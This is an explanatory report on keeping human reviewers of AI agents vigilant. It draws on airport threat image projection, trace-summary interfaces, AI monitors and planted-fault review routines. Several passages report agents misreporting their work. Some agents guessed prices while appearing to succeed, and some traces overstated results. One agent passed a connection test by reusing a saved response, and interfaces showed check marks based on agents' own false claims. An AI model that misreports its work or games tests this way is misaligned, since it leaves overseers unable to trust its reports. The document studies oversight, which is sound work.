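Airports have used planted targets on a large scale for years. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports the threat, the system immediately reveals that it was not real. Becker and colleagues write that many countries require airports to use the method. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take remedial training.

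Projection makes threats appear more often, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get, and identifies people who need help. Any of these could improve detection. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that introduced the system, compared with airports that did not. Screeners also said it made the work more engaging. But airports that adopt new technology early may differ in other ways, such as training and staffing. The authorities keep the system's performance data secret, so outsiders cannot easily check how well it works or which settings work best.

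The planted threats have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some projected images look artificial, which could undermine the method. A screener might learn to recognize the signs of a projected image and score well without getting better at recognizing a bomb.

Individual screeners' performance is also hard to measure. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling results until there are enough for a statistical analysis, and using a large and representative library of threats. For example, a screener who catches 16 of 20 projected threats in a month scores 80%, but their true detection rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 92%. A manager who chose people for retraining based on one such month would often choose the wrong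 ones.

Projection is the only one of these measures that has been part of people's daily work for years, so it has the best chance of preserving a skill. To find out whether it does, researchers would need to switch it off for some screeners and later test them on realistic threats that were never in its library. They would also have to tell the screeners that threats were common in the test, to separate fading skill from a rising criterion for reporting a threat.

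| Measure | Evidence | What it preserved | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes of manual control | One experiment and a partial replication with pilots; no benefit when badly timed | Probably checking | About 40 minutes, the rest of the experiment |
| Keeping people involved in execution | One experiment with 30 students | Quick recovery | Tested only within ten-minute trials |
| Automating the choice of action | The same experiment; a navigation experiment found the opposite | Awareness, in a fast game | Tested only within ten-minute trials |
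| Failures in training | Two small experiments | Checking for the same kind of failure | At least nine correctly handled faults |
| Bursts of frequent targets | Laboratory experiments and studies of two professions | Readiness to report targets, and sometimes sensitivity | A few dozen images |
| Scattered targets | Four experiments with students; no clear gain in sensitivity over double reading | Attention to the kinds planted | Tested only while planting continued |
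| Threat image projection | Comparisons between airports; much of the data is secret | Probably checking, possibly skill | Unknown once it stops |

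## What has been tried for reviewers of agents

The measures that helped pilots and airport screeners changed how they worked, for example by giving a task back to them or planting targets for them to find. Researchers trying to help people review agents have more often changed the trace, hoping that a clearer one will make faults easier to find.

### Three ways to summarize a run

Madeleine Grunde-McLaughlin and her colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, published three studies of this kind in February 2026 in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, who used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and runs code. Its trace lists every action, with screenshots and short summaries of groups of steps.

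In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and checked the results. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. In another task, the trace reported three items in an online order when there were two, and the participant believed the trace. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway, so some errors got through even when people saw warning signs.

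Participants found the list of steps long and repetitive. For the second study, the researchers therefore wrote three kinds of summary by hand:

- a flowchart of the agent's main actions
- a short text explaining the answer, with links to the screenshots that supported it
- a list of requirements that a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and a list of the assumptions the agent had made

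Participants saw finished runs and judged whether each answer was correct. They could also open the full trace.

| Summary | Faulty answers judged correctly | Sound answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| List of requirements | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People with the list of requirements did better on both faulty and sound answers, so they weren't simply more suspicious. But each kind of summary came with its own three tasks, and the errors in the flowchart tasks may have been harder to find. The difference between 39% and 65% is also only six judgments out of 23 and could be due to chance.

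### Why a reasonable process misled people

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that they might have followed a similar process themselves. People often judge a colleague's work this way. It can expose a bad plan, as when one participant correctly rejected an answer because the flowchart left out something the task required.

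The test fails when the plan is good but the agent carries out one step badly. A box labeled "find the youth price" looks the same whether the agent found the price or guessed it, so the outline can't help a reviewer tell the two runs apart. The outline of the bank example also sounds like good practice, and the agent's mistake is visible only in how it handled the failed test.

The list of requirements made it easier to see what was missing. One participant preferred it because it showed what the agent couldn't find, while the other summaries gave an impression of confidence that the run didn't justify. But several people found the list hard to follow without an account of the run, and they went back to the full trace more often.

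### Faster, more confident and no more accurate

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the requirements and assumptions to the steps and screenshots in the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the original trace. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Original trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% |
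| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they caught an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence when they missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants caught errors sooner with the new interface, but the published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 with either one. They gave 37 correct verdicts out of 48 with the new interface and 35 with the original trace. The difference came entirely from two sound answers that they wrongly rejected when they had the original trace.

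The new interface also made people's confidence a less reliable guide to whether they were right. They were more confident about the errors they missed than about the ones they caught. The researchers suspect that the green check marks contributed. They had based the marks on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the interface showed a check mark. Reviewers who relied on the mark were accepting the claim they were supposed to test. Participants also tended to check what was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere.

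Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, compared the effects of checked and unchecked evidence on AI reviewers, not human ones. When the models received well-organized evidence that nobody had checked, they rejected more of the faulty code but also more of the sound code, as they would if they had become readier to object. When they received the results of running the project's official tests, five of the six models judged both faulty and sound code more accurately. Developers seldom have such complete tests in ordinary work, and people may not respond as the models did. Still, a check mark is more useful if it means that software ran a check than if it repeats what the agent wrote.

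Twelve people are too few to settle how well an interface works. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' estimate of the effect on accuracy ranges from a decline of half a standard deviation to an improvement of almost a full one. If the new interface had raised the share of errors caught from 54% to 70%, a study of this size would have found a statistically significant difference only about one time in five. The gain in speed is also compatible with no effect, and the range of estimates for the rise in confidence about missed errors only just excludes no effect. Participants could search the web, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden differences between the interfaces. The study is more informative about how people make mistakes, because participants explained theirs in their own words.

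### Pointing reviewers to the evidence

A better display can help only if the trace contains evidence of the fault. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that in 72% of the failed runs it analyzed, something recorded before the failure contradicted the agent's error. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on the contradiction. A reviewer has to find that evidence among hundreds of entries.

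*HANSEL* (2026) presents a tool for checking the answers of web-browsing agents. An AI model selects the web pages that the answer depends on and highlights the relevant passages. The tool then rebuilds each page as the agent saw it, with the same search and filters, so that the user can correct a mistake there. It reduced the average number of pages to inspect from about five to just over two.

Fourteen people each did eight tasks, four with the tool and four with an ordinary chat interface that included source links. They had to submit the correct answer themselves, so the test measured whether they could both detect and repair errors. When the agent's answer was wrong, they submitted the right one 68% of the time with the tool and 61% without it, a difference of two answers out of 28. The overall gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. The gain in speed was clearer, with people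 taking an average of 130 seconds to reach a correct answer with the tool and 168 without it.

Selecting the evidence automatically introduces new errors. About 16% of the highlighted passages were irrelevant or not visible on the page, sometimes because the model treated its own reasoning as page content. The model also left out about 14% of the pages that mattered, and a reviewer who reads only the highlights won't know they are missing.

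*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that separates an agent's reasoning, actions and results and shows how long each part took. Eight people answered questions about finished runs, such as which files an agent had produced. They took 90 seconds per question and got 93% right with this display, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with an older one, although one person's very low score with the older display accounted for part of the difference in accuracy. Participants only had to find facts in the traces, not judge whether the agent's work was sound.

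Sun and colleagues designed an aid for longer runs. It groups the entries of a trace by task and links each request to the actions and responses that followed, keeping references to the original entries. An AI monitor then reads the grouped trace and lists decisions for the user to check. In 100 coding sessions where a user later objected to a decision, seven of eight AI models were better at identifying that decision with grouping than without it. The largest gain was from 0.38 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best score hardly changed.

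Long traces were harder for the monitors, as they probably are for people. Three of the models found at least one relevant entry in 67% of sessions in the shortest third, but in only 42% of sessions in the longest third. Grouping raised the figure for the longest sessions by about 11 percentage points.

Sun and colleagues also built the aid into Codex and worked through five research tasks. In one, the agent's test of its connection to an online service passed only because it reused a saved response. The agent had never contacted the live service, and it disclosed this with the aid but not without it. Five examples are too few to establish how often this would happen, and the researchers measured only how well AI monitors, not people, detected the decisions.

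### Keeping developers partly involved

Other tools try to keep developers involved while the agent works. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that learns when to ask for approval. Before each change, the agent calculates a score from 13 features, including the size of the change, its likely effects and how often the developer has refused similar ones. In the paper's demonstration, changes that scored above 0.90 went ahead silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 went ahead with a note for later review, and those below 0.20 needed approval. Developers can also set rules that the agent can't override, such as never editing a certain folder.

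The researchers tested Hedwig on 11 changes, using invented approval histories instead of real developers. They compared it with Claude Code, which they gave written instructions tailored to each simulated developer. An AI model decided which changes needed approval.

| Invented developer | Changes that needed approval | Hedwig asked about | Claude Code asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | All 4, and 2 others | 2, and no others |
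| Permissive | 0 | 4 | None |

Hedwig missed nothing, but it interrupted more often. The researchers ran each version once and call the comparison illustrative. The comparison measured how far the tool agreed with an AI model about when to ask, not whether developers would catch more faults or prefer the tool. In a separate survey of 21 software engineers, 11 wanted agents to check in at important milestones, 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 worried about losing their own understanding of the code.

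Hedwig also depends on developers reading changes before approving them. If they don't, it may treat the changes as safe and ask for approval even less often. It takes into account how carefully developers review changes, but without a study of real users, nobody knows whether that prevents the problem. Even asking at the right moment may not be enough to help users correct an agent. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a comparison of oversight strategies in which the choice of strategy had more effect on how many problematic actions users encountered than on how well they corrected them.

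*Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool meant to preserve developers' understanding of the whole project. The tool draws a diagram of what each part of a program does and how the parts connect. It highlights the parts the agent is working on, then those it has changed. The researchers randomly assigned 16 developers to use an agent either with the diagram or through chat alone. Everyone completed three 15-minute tasks, each building on the last, and then answered questions about the project.

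The two groups understood their own new features about equally well, with median scores of 6.0 and 5.5 out of 16. Developers with the diagram earned more of their points for explaining how parts of the program worked together, while those without it earned more of theirs for knowing where code was located. A reviewer can search for a location but has to read several files to understand a connection, so the diagram may have helped with the more useful kind of knowledge. With eight people in each group, this difference could be due to chance.

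Developers without the diagram took a median of 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first, while those with it barely slowed down. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison and want it repeated. They planted no faults, and every task passed its tests, so the study couldn't show whether the diagram improved fault detection. All eight people who used the diagram said they had accepted at least some changes without really checking them.

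### Five remedies that change the work

Mitchell and colleagues list remedies that change both what people see and how they work, but don't test any of them. In the table, "borrowed" means the evidence comes from other kinds of work, and "untested" means the paper proposes the remedy but doesn't report a test on people who review agents.

| Remedy | Status |
|---|---|
| Recording one's own judgment first | Borrowed from research on decisions made with AI advice |
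| Planted faults | Partly tested on people reviewing agents' code; also borrowed from airport screening |
| Regular work without AI | Untested |
| Rotation between tasks | Borrowed from flight simulations |
| Retrospective audits | Tested for comparing agents' summaries with their actions; untested as a way to improve reviewers |

Recording a judgment first means deciding what you think before you see the AI's recommendation, so that it doesn't sway you. A trace reviewer can't solve the whole task in advance, but before reading the summary they could write down a few cases the work must handle, such as very small balances in the bank's interest calculation. Many of the developers Dissanayake and colleagues studied checked the code without examining any particular requirement, and a list like this would address that. It wouldn't help a reviewer who can't think of the right case. Mitchell and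 colleagues also acknowledge that people may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

The most relevant evidence on planted faults comes from a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which developers found more silent defects after seeing their earlier results, although no comparison group went without this feedback. Mitchell and colleagues call a missed planted fault direct evidence of degraded judgment, and suggest using it to trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. One miss isn't enough evidence for that, since a reviewer who usually catches 40% of faults will miss most of them even when their judgment is no worse than usual. A miss also doesn't show which response would help, because someone who never opened the faulty step may need a break or a smaller workload, while someone who read it and saw nothing wrong needs training.

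The argument for regular work without AI is that people lose skills they don't use. The joystick experiment suggests that doing a task helps beginners learn to monitor it, but the evidence that experts lose skill through disuse is weaker. No study described so far shows how many hours of programming a reviewer would need to stay competent.

Rotation can mean moving people between tasks, or having them do the same task sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Mitchell and colleagues cite the 1996 experiment in which ten minutes of manual control improved later monitoring. Changing tasks may also relieve fatigue, but a reviewer who moves too often might never get to know any one part of the code.

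In a retrospective audit, someone re-examines past approvals. This can uncover silent defects that everyone missed and give reviewers feedback they would otherwise never get. Auditors can also compare agents' summaries with the recorded actions, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did, and software can do much of this work.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring people's oversight is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Reviewers whose pay depended on finding planted faults might learn to recognize signs that a fault was planted instead of learning to recognize the faults themselves.

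### An illustration: a routine for ten developers

The following routine is an untested illustration. Ten developers each work 40 hours a week, and their agents complete 200 runs a week. Forty of these runs affect payments, customer data or access rights. About 5% of all runs are faulty.

| Part of the routine | Calculation | Hours per week |
|---|---|---|
| Review every high-stakes run | 40 runs × 30 minutes | 20 |
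| Review a random tenth of the other runs | 16 runs × 15 minutes | 4 |
| Plant one fault for each developer | 10 faults × 60 minutes | 10 |
| Audit past approvals | 4 runs × 30 minutes | 2 |
| Work without AI | 10 developers × 1 hour | 10 |
| Total | | 46 |

The total is 4.6 hours per developer, or about 12% of the working week. Reviewing all 200 runs for half an hour each would take 100 hours.

Someone other than the person who set the task reviews each high-stakes run. The reviewer first writes down what a correct result must do, then checks the changed code, the trace and the summary, in that order. The reviewer also runs at least one case that the agent didn't try.

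Each planted fault takes an hour, with 15 minutes to prepare it, 30 to review it and 15 to discuss the result. A different developer prepares the faults each month. The faults go into copies of real runs that nobody can release by accident. They vary in kind because the students in Becker's experiments improved only at finding the kind of target they often encountered. The planted faults raise the share of faulty runs from 5% to about 19% among the 66 that the team reviews each week. This should make reviewers readier to object, so the team should expect some extra false alarms.

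The main measures are the share of planted faults that reviewers catch and locate and the share of sound runs they wrongly reject. If the first rises and the second doesn't, reviewers have become better at telling faulty work from sound work. To test whether they have learned a general skill, the team would look at how well they do on the first few faults of each new kind. The review tool would also record whether the reviewer opened the faulty step, to show whether a missed fault came from too little checking or too little skill.

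Ten faults a week add up to 120 in 12 weeks. If the team catches 40% of them, its true rate is probably between 31% and 49%. A comparison with the next 12 weeks would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 58%, but could easily miss a smaller one. Individual developers' results would be much less certain, because each developer would see only 12 faults. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), for example, an AI auditor found ten of 12 planted defects, and the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate ran from 55% to 95%. The team should therefore report only its combined results, which would also reduce the temptation to use them in performance reviews.

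Even a clear rise wouldn't prove that the routine caused it, since the developers might have improved anyway or the later faults might have been easier. To control for this, half the team could start the routine 12 weeks after the other half, while everyone received planted faults from the beginning. But with 60 faults in each half, the comparison would reliably detect only a rise of at least about 25 percentage points. Several teams would have to pool their results to detect a smaller rise.

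### Whether the routine uses up the time agents save

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that studying traces partly defeats the purpose of delegating. If agents save the ten developers 100 hours a week, the routine uses up almost half of that time. If agents save only 40 hours, the routine takes longer than the time they save, and the team would be better off without the agents or the routine.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further and calls human review of AI-written code a dead end. It argues that agents produce code faster than people can review it, so the queue keeps growing and people approve whatever looks right and passes its tests. It proposes that agents take over reviewing as well, because they can inspect every change without getting tired. The argument about volume is strong, since a team can't review every run if the number of runs keeps doubling, but the case for handing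 over all the reviewing is weaker. Even the best monitors that Sun and colleagues tested scored only about half the available points for identifying the decisions users objected to. Relying on an AI reviewer's flags also risks automation bias.

The usual reply to the objection about time is that reviewers can concentrate on the runs where a mistake would do the most harm. In the illustration, two of the 40 high-stakes runs are faulty each week. Suppose reviewers catch 40% of faults, wrongly reject 10% of sound runs and spend half an hour on each false alarm. They would then spend about 27 hours for each fault they catch. That would be worthwhile for an error that overpays thousands of customers, but not for a minor one such as a button in the wrong color.

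The planted faults, audits and unaided work are harder to justify. They take 22 hours a week. If they raised the hit rate from 40% to 60%, reviewers would catch an extra 0.4 high-stakes faults a week, which is 55 hours of work per extra fault. The effective figure would be lower if the unaided work produced something useful, or if reviewers would otherwise have lost some of their skill. A team could also start with the parts that take less time and add unaided work only if its hit rate began to fall.

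People can concentrate on high-stakes work only if they recognize it. In interviews before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues found that 12 regular users of AI already checked important work more carefully, but checked less when they were in a hurry. Some realized only afterward that they had accepted something without evaluating it. A team can reduce this problem by deciding in advance which files and actions always need review, so nobody has to decide just before a deadline.

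Such rules will still miss some harmful runs. A rule about payments and customer data might not cover the sales report, even if managers use it to decide how much stock to order. The random sample is meant to catch cases like this, but each of the other 160 runs has only a one in ten chance of being reviewed, and even then the reviewer may miss the fault.
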